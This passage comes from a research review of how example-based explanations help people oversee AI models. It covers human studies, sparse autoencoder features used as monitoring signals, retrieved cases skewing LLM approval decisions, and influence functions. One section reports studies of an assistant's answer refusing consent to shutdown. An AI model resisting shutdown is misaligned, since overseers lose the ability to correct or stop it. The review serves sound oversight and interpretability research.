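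Overall accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%, because people would reject about three more correct labels for every additional error they caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. People might also reject fewer correct and incorrect labels once they noticed that most labels were correct.

### Showing the model's earlier mistakes

When a search is limited to the predicted class, every case it returns has a true label that matches the model's answer, so the labels can never give a reason to doubt that answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) instead searched the whole training set and showed the two nearest cases, each with its true label and the label the model had given it.

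The 26 participants each did one of two tasks. In one, they read a table of facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. Participants first judged 16 items alone, then judged the same items again with the model's prediction. Half of the items now came with similar cases, and half with a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction. The model was right on ten of the 16 items (62.5%).

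| Items judged correctly | Alone | With features | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With similar cases, people did better than they had alone and better than the model. When the model was wrong, they gave the right answer in 34 of 78 judgments (44%), compared with 16 of 78 (21%) with feature-based explanations, so similar cases reduced overreliance relative to feature-based ones. But people were about as accurate on these items as they had been alone. No group saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether similar cases would have helped more than a prediction alone.

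Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the model had been right about the two cited cases. Their combined counts for both tasks show where the benefit came from.

| Model's record on the two cited cases | Judgments where the model was right about the new case | Judgments where it was wrong | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| Right about one | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
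| Wrong about both | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

When the model had been wrong about both cited cases, it was also wrong about the new case every time, and people nearly always gave the right answer. Without this warning, people corrected only 14 of 55 errors, or about a quarter. A mix of one mistake and one success did not help, and was common when the model was right. Recordings of participants thinking aloud support this reading, since most were eager to reject a prediction once they saw that the model had been wrong about both cases.

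This study is small and exploratory, and the judgments in the table are not independent because each person made several. Most participants also had experience with machine learning, which may have made them quicker to look for signs of an unreliable model. But the pattern is strong and consistent with another study's result. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had labelled correctly, and found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations did. Leaving out the model's mistakes would have removed the examples that could warn people the model was unreliable.

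The warning also depends on which cases the software searches. Many neural networks learn to label all their training images correctly. If the software searched only those images, the network would have labelled every neighbour of a new X-ray correctly, however unreliable it was on new patients. To get a useful warning, a hospital would have to search cases that the network had not trained on.

True labels also helped people correct the model's answers. For example, the model labelled one biography "teacher", but both cited cases were professors. All three biographies mentioned what one participant called "sophisticated" art venues, so the participant correctly changed the answer to "professor". Copying the nearest case's true label gave the right answer only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions. Participants did better by also considering whether the cases were comparable.

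Eleven participants preferred feature-based explanations, mostly because they found them easier to take in, but seven of those eleven did better with similar cases.

### When the model is confident

By contrast, a stock-trading study by Cau and others found that when the model was wrong but highly confident, people relied on it more with example-based explanations than with explanations based on features or rules. Cau and Spano (2025) summarise this main result in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*.

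The confidence score may partly explain why these results differ from those of the income and biography tasks, where several participants said they would have liked the system to indicate its uncertainty. The dog-breed results are consistent with this, since people shown neighbours rejected 56% of wrong breeds when confidence was low and 19% when it was high. But people shown only the score also rejected far fewer confident errors, so a high score reduces rejections with or without neighbours. High confidence may lead overseers to look for reasons to agree and to treat a similar-looking case as one.

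Cau and Spano confirmed the effect of model confidence in an experiment with 288 people who each decided on eight loan applications. High model confidence significantly increased people's reliance on the model and reduced the mental effort they reported. The experiment also compared examples with other explanations, including counterfactuals. People found the counterfactuals harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them. The researchers link this improvement to greater reliance on the model when it was right, so the result is not evidence that counterfactuals help people catch errors.

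### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what the display could reveal about an error. The comparison groups in the table below saw only a confidence score in the ImageNet and dog experiments, neighbours from the predicted class in the two bird experiments, and feature-based explanations in the income and profession experiments.

| Task | What could contradict a wrong label | Errors caught: comparison group | Errors caught: test group |
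|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the neighbours' appearance | 61% | 63% |
| Dogs | the neighbours' appearance | 42% | 33% |
| Birds, with boxes | appearance and poorly matched parts | 39% | 53% |
| Birds, with rival classes | a better match from another class | 22% | 49% |
| Income and professions | true labels and the model's earlier mistakes | 21% | 44% |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because the people, models and errors were different, so the direction of each change is more informative. Neighbours from the predicted class did harm, or helped only a little, when only their appearance could contradict the label. The three displays that added other evidence against the label all helped people catch errors.

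Visible differences explain much of the contrast between ImageNet and dogs, since the classifier and the display were the same. Anyone can notice that a cited lorikeet looks wrong, but a cited dog of a similar breed looks right to viewers who don't know what to check. However, people also know more about everyday objects than about dog breeds, so this contrast can't separate the effect of visible differences from that of prior knowledge.

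In the 2021 experiment, participants reported before each judgment whether they knew the class. Those shown neighbours said they knew it in 82% of the ImageNet judgments but only 39% of the dog judgments. Yet they were no more accurate on breeds they knew (56.4% of labels judged correctly) than on breeds they didn't (57.8%). Prior knowledge may still help, but catching an error depends on knowing how the two breeds differ. Somebody who knows what a Gordon setter looks like may still accept that label on a picture of a mountain dog. Ford and Keane's results with unfamiliar Kannada digits also suggest that such knowledge matters.

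Machine-learning expertise made little difference in the ImageNet task. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of labels correctly, compared with 76.1% for laypeople with the same display.

Examples from rival classes supply part of the knowledge people lack. Someone who has never heard of an elegant tern can still see that it matches the new bird better than a Caspian tern does. This fits the finding that people more easily notice differences between corresponding parts, such as the two terns' bills. It also fits the butterfly and X-ray experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which changing only the example from the other class greatly changed people's accuracy. The five-class experiment is the best evidence for this remedy because it kept the number of pictures the same, so its results can't be due to people having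 more to look at.

True labels can also show that the model fails on cases like the new one, even if the overseer can't see why. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the five people who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 70.0% with similar cases, but only to 52.5% with feature-based explanations. People chosen for their low scores would probably have improved anyway, but that applies to both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't explain the gap. This suggests that true labels are most useful to those who know least, but five people are too few to be sure.

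A radiologist may need less of this help than the participants in these experiments, none of whom were judging images in their own profession. Fluid from heart failure, like pneumonia, can cause hazy patches on an X-ray. A layperson who sees three pneumonia cases with similar patches has no reason to think of heart failure, while a radiologist would probably consider it without a prompt. But medical training can't tell a radiologist how often the model confuses the two. To show that, the display would have to include the heart-failure cases that the model labelled "pneumonia", which a search limited to true pneumonia cases leaves out.

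## Can examples show what a feature inside a model responds to?

Examples can also help people understand one part of a model instead of one answer. Suppose a number inside an X-ray classifier is high for a few images and near zero for the rest. A researcher runs 50,000 X-rays through the classifier and looks at the nine with the highest values. If all nine show a pacemaker, the researcher may conclude that the number represents pacemakers. Researchers call the number's value for a given input its activation, and they call these nine images top-activating examples. An overseer who knew that the classifier had a pacemaker feature could then check whether the feature affected pneumonia diagnoses.

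The person has to work out what the examples have in common, and there may be several answers. Nine patients with pacemakers are probably also elderly, so the feature might respond to signs of age rather than to the pacemaker. As with the red, round objects in the first section, the examples alone can't show which.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest internal number to examine is the output of a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of patterns from a large learned collection:

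embedding ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern, written as a fixed list of numbers the same length as the embedding, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards an accurate sum in which nearly all the z's are zero. For example, an autoencoder might have 7,680 patterns and use only 38 of them for any one patch of an image. Researchers treat each z as a feature and look up its top-activating examples.

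This training does not require features to match human concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual quality measures for sparse autoencoders in image models with a score that they had checked in a user study. The usual measures did not correlate with that score or with one another. To find out whether people understand a feature, researchers have to test people or use a measure that they have checked against people.

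### Guessing which image activates a feature

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test of features in the middle of an image network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly, so chance was 50%. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images generated to maximise the activation. Without examples, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, people familiar with such networks did no better than laypeople.

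*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine image models with more than 1,900 online participants. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine models and did not improve with larger models or larger training sets.

In both studies, one of the two new images came from the very top of the feature's range and the other from the very bottom. For two models, Zimmermann's team also tested new images from less extreme positions while keeping the examples the same. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the 95th and 85th. People therefore learn much less from top-activating examples about how a feature responds to more ordinary inputs, which are most of what an overseer sees.

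People can also pass this test without knowing what the feature responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which should have revealed almost nothing. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one of the 2023 models, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. They could see the weakly activating images and work by elimination. If those images show corn, a new image of corn is probably the wrong choice.

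Elimination can't explain all of the earlier success, because people still scored 73% when Borowski and colleagues showed them a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. But elimination does make the models hard to compare. In 2023, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. The reversal depends on the method of correction. As a share of the possible improvement over baseline, the two models are practically tied, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32.

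### Pointing and describing

Colin's team designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate and used them to compare six image models. ViT-S and ViT-B are classifiers trained on labels. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. All except ViT-S are similar in size.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. For each of 559 varied photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most to each model's classification, which gave about 5,900 different features in total. For each feature, participants saw nine top-activating photographs, heat maps showing where the feature was active in them, and a synthetic image.

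In the pointing task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be most active. The score depends on how the feature's activation at that spot ranks within the photograph, with 50 for average activation and 100 for the most active spot. If the feature is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of the photograph is below average, a click on a spot more active than 90% of the photograph scores 75, because it ranks halfway between the average and the top. If the activation is spread out and only half the photograph is below average, a click at the same rank scores 90.

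The paper treats 50 as chance. Random clicks would average 50 on the second of these features but only 35 on the first, because most would land in the inactive area. So the chance level still varies between features, though here the variation puts concentrated features at a disadvantage.

In the description task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP scored how well the description matched the most active regions of the nine photographs. This plausibility score averaged 0.19 when the description and the photographs belonged to different features. A text model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the attention checks.

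| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the first three measures. Measured from the 0.19 baseline, SigLIP's plausibility score is about a quarter lower than ViT-B's, although the raw scores are close. Using CLIP for the scoring could have favoured some models, so the researchers repeated it with six other image-text models and got similar results. The pointing task has a possible shortcut, since someone who always clicks on the main object will do well on any feature that responds to main objects, and classifiers may have more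 of these features.

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on pointing and on agreement between descriptions. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A researcher's confidence about the pattern in nine photographs is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is right.

### What six models can support

Colin's team also looked for model properties that correlated with more interpretable features. The table shows some of these correlations across the six models. The similarity datasets THINGS and Levels were introduced earlier, and NIGHTS covers finer visual resemblance.

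| Property of the model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated its features' activations are | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Matches people on broad categories (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Matches people on broad categories (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matches people on fine distinctions (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Matches people on fine distinctions (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
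| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Models that agreed with people about broad categories had more interpretable features, while agreement on fine distinctions made no clear difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that people understand a feature more easily if the model groups things into the categories people use.

With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so only the first two rows qualify. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.09 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.20 runs from −0.73 to 0.87. These intervals largely overlap, so the data don't establish that broad agreement matters more than fine agreement. The properties may also vary together, as the paper acknowledges. If models with concentrated activations also match people on broad categories, six models are too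 few to tell which property helps.

The result for broad categories also conflicts with figures from Muttenthaler and colleagues. They tested counterparts of four of these models on broad triplets and found that DINOv2 agreed with people most, followed by SigLIP, ViT-S and ViT-B. The order is reversed for the pointing scores. The two studies may have used different versions of the models or measured similarity differently, but a finding that depends on such choices is only a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing one model's agreement with people on broad categories and seeing whether its features became easier to understand.

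### One neuron, three meanings

Everyone in these experiments saw examples from one collection of images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the choice of collection can change what a neuron appears to respond to. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to descriptions of events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

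Each collection alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron that doesn't hold in general. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Each sentence's embedding is two numbers, and the neuron's activation is the first. Quora questions about songs lie at (5, 9) and other Quora questions at (2, 8), while Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie at (5, 1) and other Wikipedia sentences at (2, 2). The top examples are about songs in Quora and dated events in Wikipedia, both with an activation of 5, although the two kinds of sentence are far apart in the embedding space.

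To see how common the problem was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how researchers had chosen the sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences.

The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent anything in particular. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will tend to be alike. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since one annotator reported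 40 patterns in 25 directions and another only 23 in 40.

### Newer language models

Sparse autoencoders should help if the trouble is that single neurons mix several features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested 56 autoencoder features from a small language model. A person saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the one that didn't. The average score was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. For one feature in seven, the score was below 30%. The researchers judged the texts themselves, so other people might do worse.

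The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.84. This supports the common practice of using a language model in place of a person. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from its top-activating texts, then uses only that description to sort 20 other texts by whether they activate the neuron. It sorted 86.6% of the texts correctly for a model designed to have few active neurons at once, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width.

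High scores of this kind have the same weakness as the patterns in BERT. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those from trained models. A good score shows that the examples have something in common, but not that the model learned it.

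The examples can also leave out much of what a feature responds to. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose 45 stored examples mostly involved the word "the". When the researchers tried every word and word fragment in the model's vocabulary, 22 activated the feature, and none of those appeared in the examples. They included "Nel" and "Nella", which are Italian for "in the". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that descriptions based on top examples are similarly biased, reflecting one or a few languages and missing weaker activations in others.

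A feature can also stay inactive on a text that a person would expect to activate it. This matters if an overseer wants to use a feature, such as one for "harmful request", as an alarm. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that had scored well for interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

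To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples and unrelated texts, and had people rate them all blind. People rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples. This is a similarity gap inside the model, because texts that look the same to a person can differ in whether they activate the feature.

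Most features responded reliably, but the test covered only about a fifth of the features sampled, those that were common and also worked on short extracts. The average response rate was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 92% to 94% in those with about 65,000 features to 85% to 87% in those with a million.

Short descriptions hide such differences. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that people had given the same brief label to many distinct features, so an overseer who reads only the label can't tell them apart. One remedy is to let people test their own guesses. The tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature's example texts and lets the user type in a new one to see whether it activates the feature.

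### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

To type in a useful test, the overseer needs some idea of what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the overseer has no such idea. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class.

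One explanation they tested, a form of training-data attribution, ranks training images by their estimated influence on the model's answer. When the test image contained the cue, the defective model's top-ranked training images contained it more often, so someone who suspected the cue could confirm it. When the test image lacked the cue, the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the defective model's rankings from a sound model's, so a hospital checking the model on untagged X-rays would have had no warning.

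They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and only some knew about the possible cues. The table shows the median ratings. "Concept scores" measure how much the model depends on a concept the user specified in advance.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
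|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prediction only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With ranked training images, the median rating was 3 whether the model was sound or defective. Among people who had not been told about the cues, the images lowered ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. People clearly rejected the defective model only when they knew about the cues and had concept scores. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may do so.

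One advantage of top-activating examples, which Adebayo's experiment did not include, is that they can reveal a cue nobody has thought of. If a model has a feature for hospital tags, sorting a large collection of X-rays by that feature will bring the tagged ones to the top. But the collection has to include tagged images, and someone has to reach that feature among thousands and notice the tags instead of the bones, which would be harder if the cue were a blurred background.

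## What do similar texts explain about a language model's answer?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are set during training. A document can therefore affect an answer by being in the model's input or by having been in its training data. Users may see four kinds of text that look like "similar cases", some of which may not have affected the answer.

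| What the user sees | Could it have caused the answer? | What its resemblance to the question shows |
|---|---|---|
| A text that software retrieved before the answer | Yes, because it was in the model's input | Why the search picked it, but not how the model used it |
| A text that software matched to the finished answer | Only through training, and the match doesn't show that it did | That some of the wording is the same |
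| A training text with a high estimated influence | Yes, if the estimate is right | Little, since influential texts need not resemble the question |
| A precedent that the model wrote | Only if the model wrote it before the answer | Little, since a model can make up a case that fits |

### Past cases in the model's input

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant texts and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how past cases affect a model's decisions about refunds, warranties and claims. In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so it could support either approval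 or denial.

The researchers gave 65 close calls of this kind to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each came with three past cases that were nearly identical to the request. The facts of the past cases called either for approval (no hot water at all, for example) or for denial (the guests had left the tap running). The researchers also varied the decision recorded on each case, so it did not always fit the facts. The table shows how often the model approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5% of the requests.

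| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as DENY | No decision recorded | Recorded as APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Called for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the decisions recorded in the past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points. Stronger facts in those cases lowered it, apparently because they made the new request look weak by comparison. For instance, when a past case involved guests who had no water at all, the model called ten minutes of hot water "a minor inconvenience". Even when strong cases were correctly marked APPROVE, the model approved fewer requests than it did without any cases. A clerk who saw an approval next to three such cases would naturally assume that they supported it, although on average they made approval less likely.

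Among newer and larger models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and two larger GPT models did not. But all six approved requests less often, by 13 to 41 points, when the facts of the past cases called for approval than when they called for denial. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong cut the effect of the recorded decisions from 39.0 to 21.8 points. The effects are probably smaller for clear-cut requests, which the researchers left out.

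A user can't tell from the screen whether a case made the model's answer more or less likely. Someone who can edit the input can find out by removing the case, or changing its recorded decision, and asking the model again several times.

### Precedents that the model writes

A model can also cite a case without retrieving anything. If it writes the precedent after its verdict, the words of the precedent can't have affected the verdict. If it writes the precedent first, those words become part of the text the model continues, so they can affect the verdict even if the case never existed.

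A close resemblance is weak evidence here, because the model may have adapted the details of the case to the question. The user has to check that the case exists and that the court decided it as described. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that Stanford researchers tested four older models on this kind of knowledge. In one task, a model had to state the core legal question of a case, given its name and citation. GPT-4 did best and Llama 2 worst.

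Asking the model what it relied on is not a dependable check either. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) finds that training on counterfactual cases makes models better at correctly naming the information that changed their answers. Some of the models' statements identified the right information but gave the wrong source, such as saying the user had provided an answer key that was in the operator's instructions.

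### Exact matches in the training data

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for an answer's wording in the training data after the model has finished writing. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of them, the data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the steps:

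1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It scores each stretch by multiplying together how common each of its tokens is. Long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores, and the software keeps those. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how many of their words they share with the question and the whole answer, giving rare words more weight.

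The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displayed training documents that contained the same words. The user can often follow a link to the original web page and judge whether the source is reliable.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document shown or that they are true, since a model can repeat a common falsehood word for word. The developers warn users not to interpret the documents "as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. The documents may also be about a different subject. On a scale from 0 to 3, an expert rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at 1.90 on average and the top five at 1.43, though the developers later improved the ranking.

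The absence of a match proves little, because small changes in wording can prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

### Estimating influence, step by step

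Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its answer would change if a training text had counted for more or less during training. The most similar text may not be the most influential.

Suppose a model with only two adjustable parameters, 1 and −1, has to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Its training data include text A, "France's capital city is Paris", and text B, "The 1924 Olympics took place in Paris". The words before "Paris" have the embedding (3, 1) in the prompt, (4, 1) in text A and (2, 2) in text B. The model multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching parameter and adds the results, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the prompt. The logistic function converts this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, for "Paris". The same calculation gives 95% for text A and 50% for text B.

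1. **Loss.** The loss on each text is −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct word. It is small for text A, which the model already predicts well, and larger for text B.
2. **Gradient.** The gradient lists how the loss changes as each parameter changes. In this model it is the embedding multiplied by −(1 − p). Leaving out the minus signs, which cancel in the next step, the gradient is 0.119 × (3, 1) for the question, 0.047 × (4, 1) for text A and 0.5 × (2, 2) for text B.
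3. **Gradient similarity.** The dot product of two gradients measures how far a training step on one text would also improve the prediction for the other. With the question, it is 0.119 × 0.047 × 13 ≈ 0.07 for text A and 0.119 × 0.5 × 8 ≈ 0.48 for text B.
4. **Curvature.** An influence function also accounts for how sharply the average loss over the training data bends as each parameter changes. Where it bends sharply, one text can't move the parameter far. The formula is

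influence = ∇L(question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(text)

Here ∇L is a gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of these curvatures. If the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the two don't interact, the second parameter's product in the sum doubles.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the question | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Influence | 0.08 | 0.60 |
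| Gradient cosine | 0.997 | 0.894 |

Text A is closer to the question and states the fact, but text B has more than seven times the influence because the model still has more to learn from it. With 100 training texts, adding a second copy of text B would raise the log probability of "Paris" by about 0.006. Cosine similarity ignores the gradients' lengths, so it ranks text A first again.

In a real model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss can't fall any further, which is rarely true of large networks.

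### Which measure gives sensible examples?

Before researchers applied these methods to large language models, Hanawa and colleagues compared them on small classifiers of images, text and tables. Besides the check with an untrained model, they ran two tests of whether the top-ranked training example would make sense to a user. In the class test, they checked whether that example belonged to the class the model predicted. For the subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. They then checked, for example, whether the top example for a cat was another cat rather than something else in its group.

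| Measure | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between last-layer embeddings | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Gradient dot product | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions and dot products did badly because a few training examples had extremely large gradients and ranked first for many unrelated inputs. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by ignoring the size of the gradient, and Hanawa and colleagues recommended it. But the tests involved no human participants and measured only whether an example seems sensible. An example with a large gradient may have strongly affected the model even if it looks irrelevant.

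The near-perfect class score also has a drawback for an overseer. The method computes the gradient for a new input using the label that the model predicted, which favours training examples with that label even if the prediction is wrong.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the texts that most influenced an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer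 Hal is sorry that its human colleagues are leaving. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These texts shared few words with the answer but had the same theme of wanting to go on living.

Simple facts were an exception. When the models completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the top 100 texts often contained the necessary information, whatever the model's size. A text had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question, which a human reader would not expect, since the reversed sentence might state the same fact.

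No single text explained much. In another test, the assistant rejected a proposal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, and the most influential text for the largest model had an influence of 0.126. Adding a copy of that text to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e^0.126, or about 1.13. That is a tiny change, since the answer was several sentences long and its exact wording was very unlikely to begin with. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers they examined came from the combined effect of many texts. An overseer who sees only the top three therefore sees a small part of the cause.

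The researchers searched only part of the training data and left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The model that gave the shutdown answer had been through that later training, which may have influenced the answer more than any of the texts they found.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

Factual questions allow a clearer test, because a text either states the fact or does not. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. For 5,415 facts, they compared two ordinary search methods with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method.

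A second AI model judged whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. The measure of a retrieved passage's influence was how much the probability of the correct answer rose after the finished model took one more training step on that passage.

| Method | Top ten include a passage that states the fact | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
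| Gradients (TrackStar) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word overlap was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that a person would accept as evidence, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

Many influential passages seem to have made the answer more likely in general. At least part of the answer's name appeared in 62% of TrackStar's top passages. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about another man named Alemayehu, which suggests the model guessed from his first name. Other results were noise. For where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

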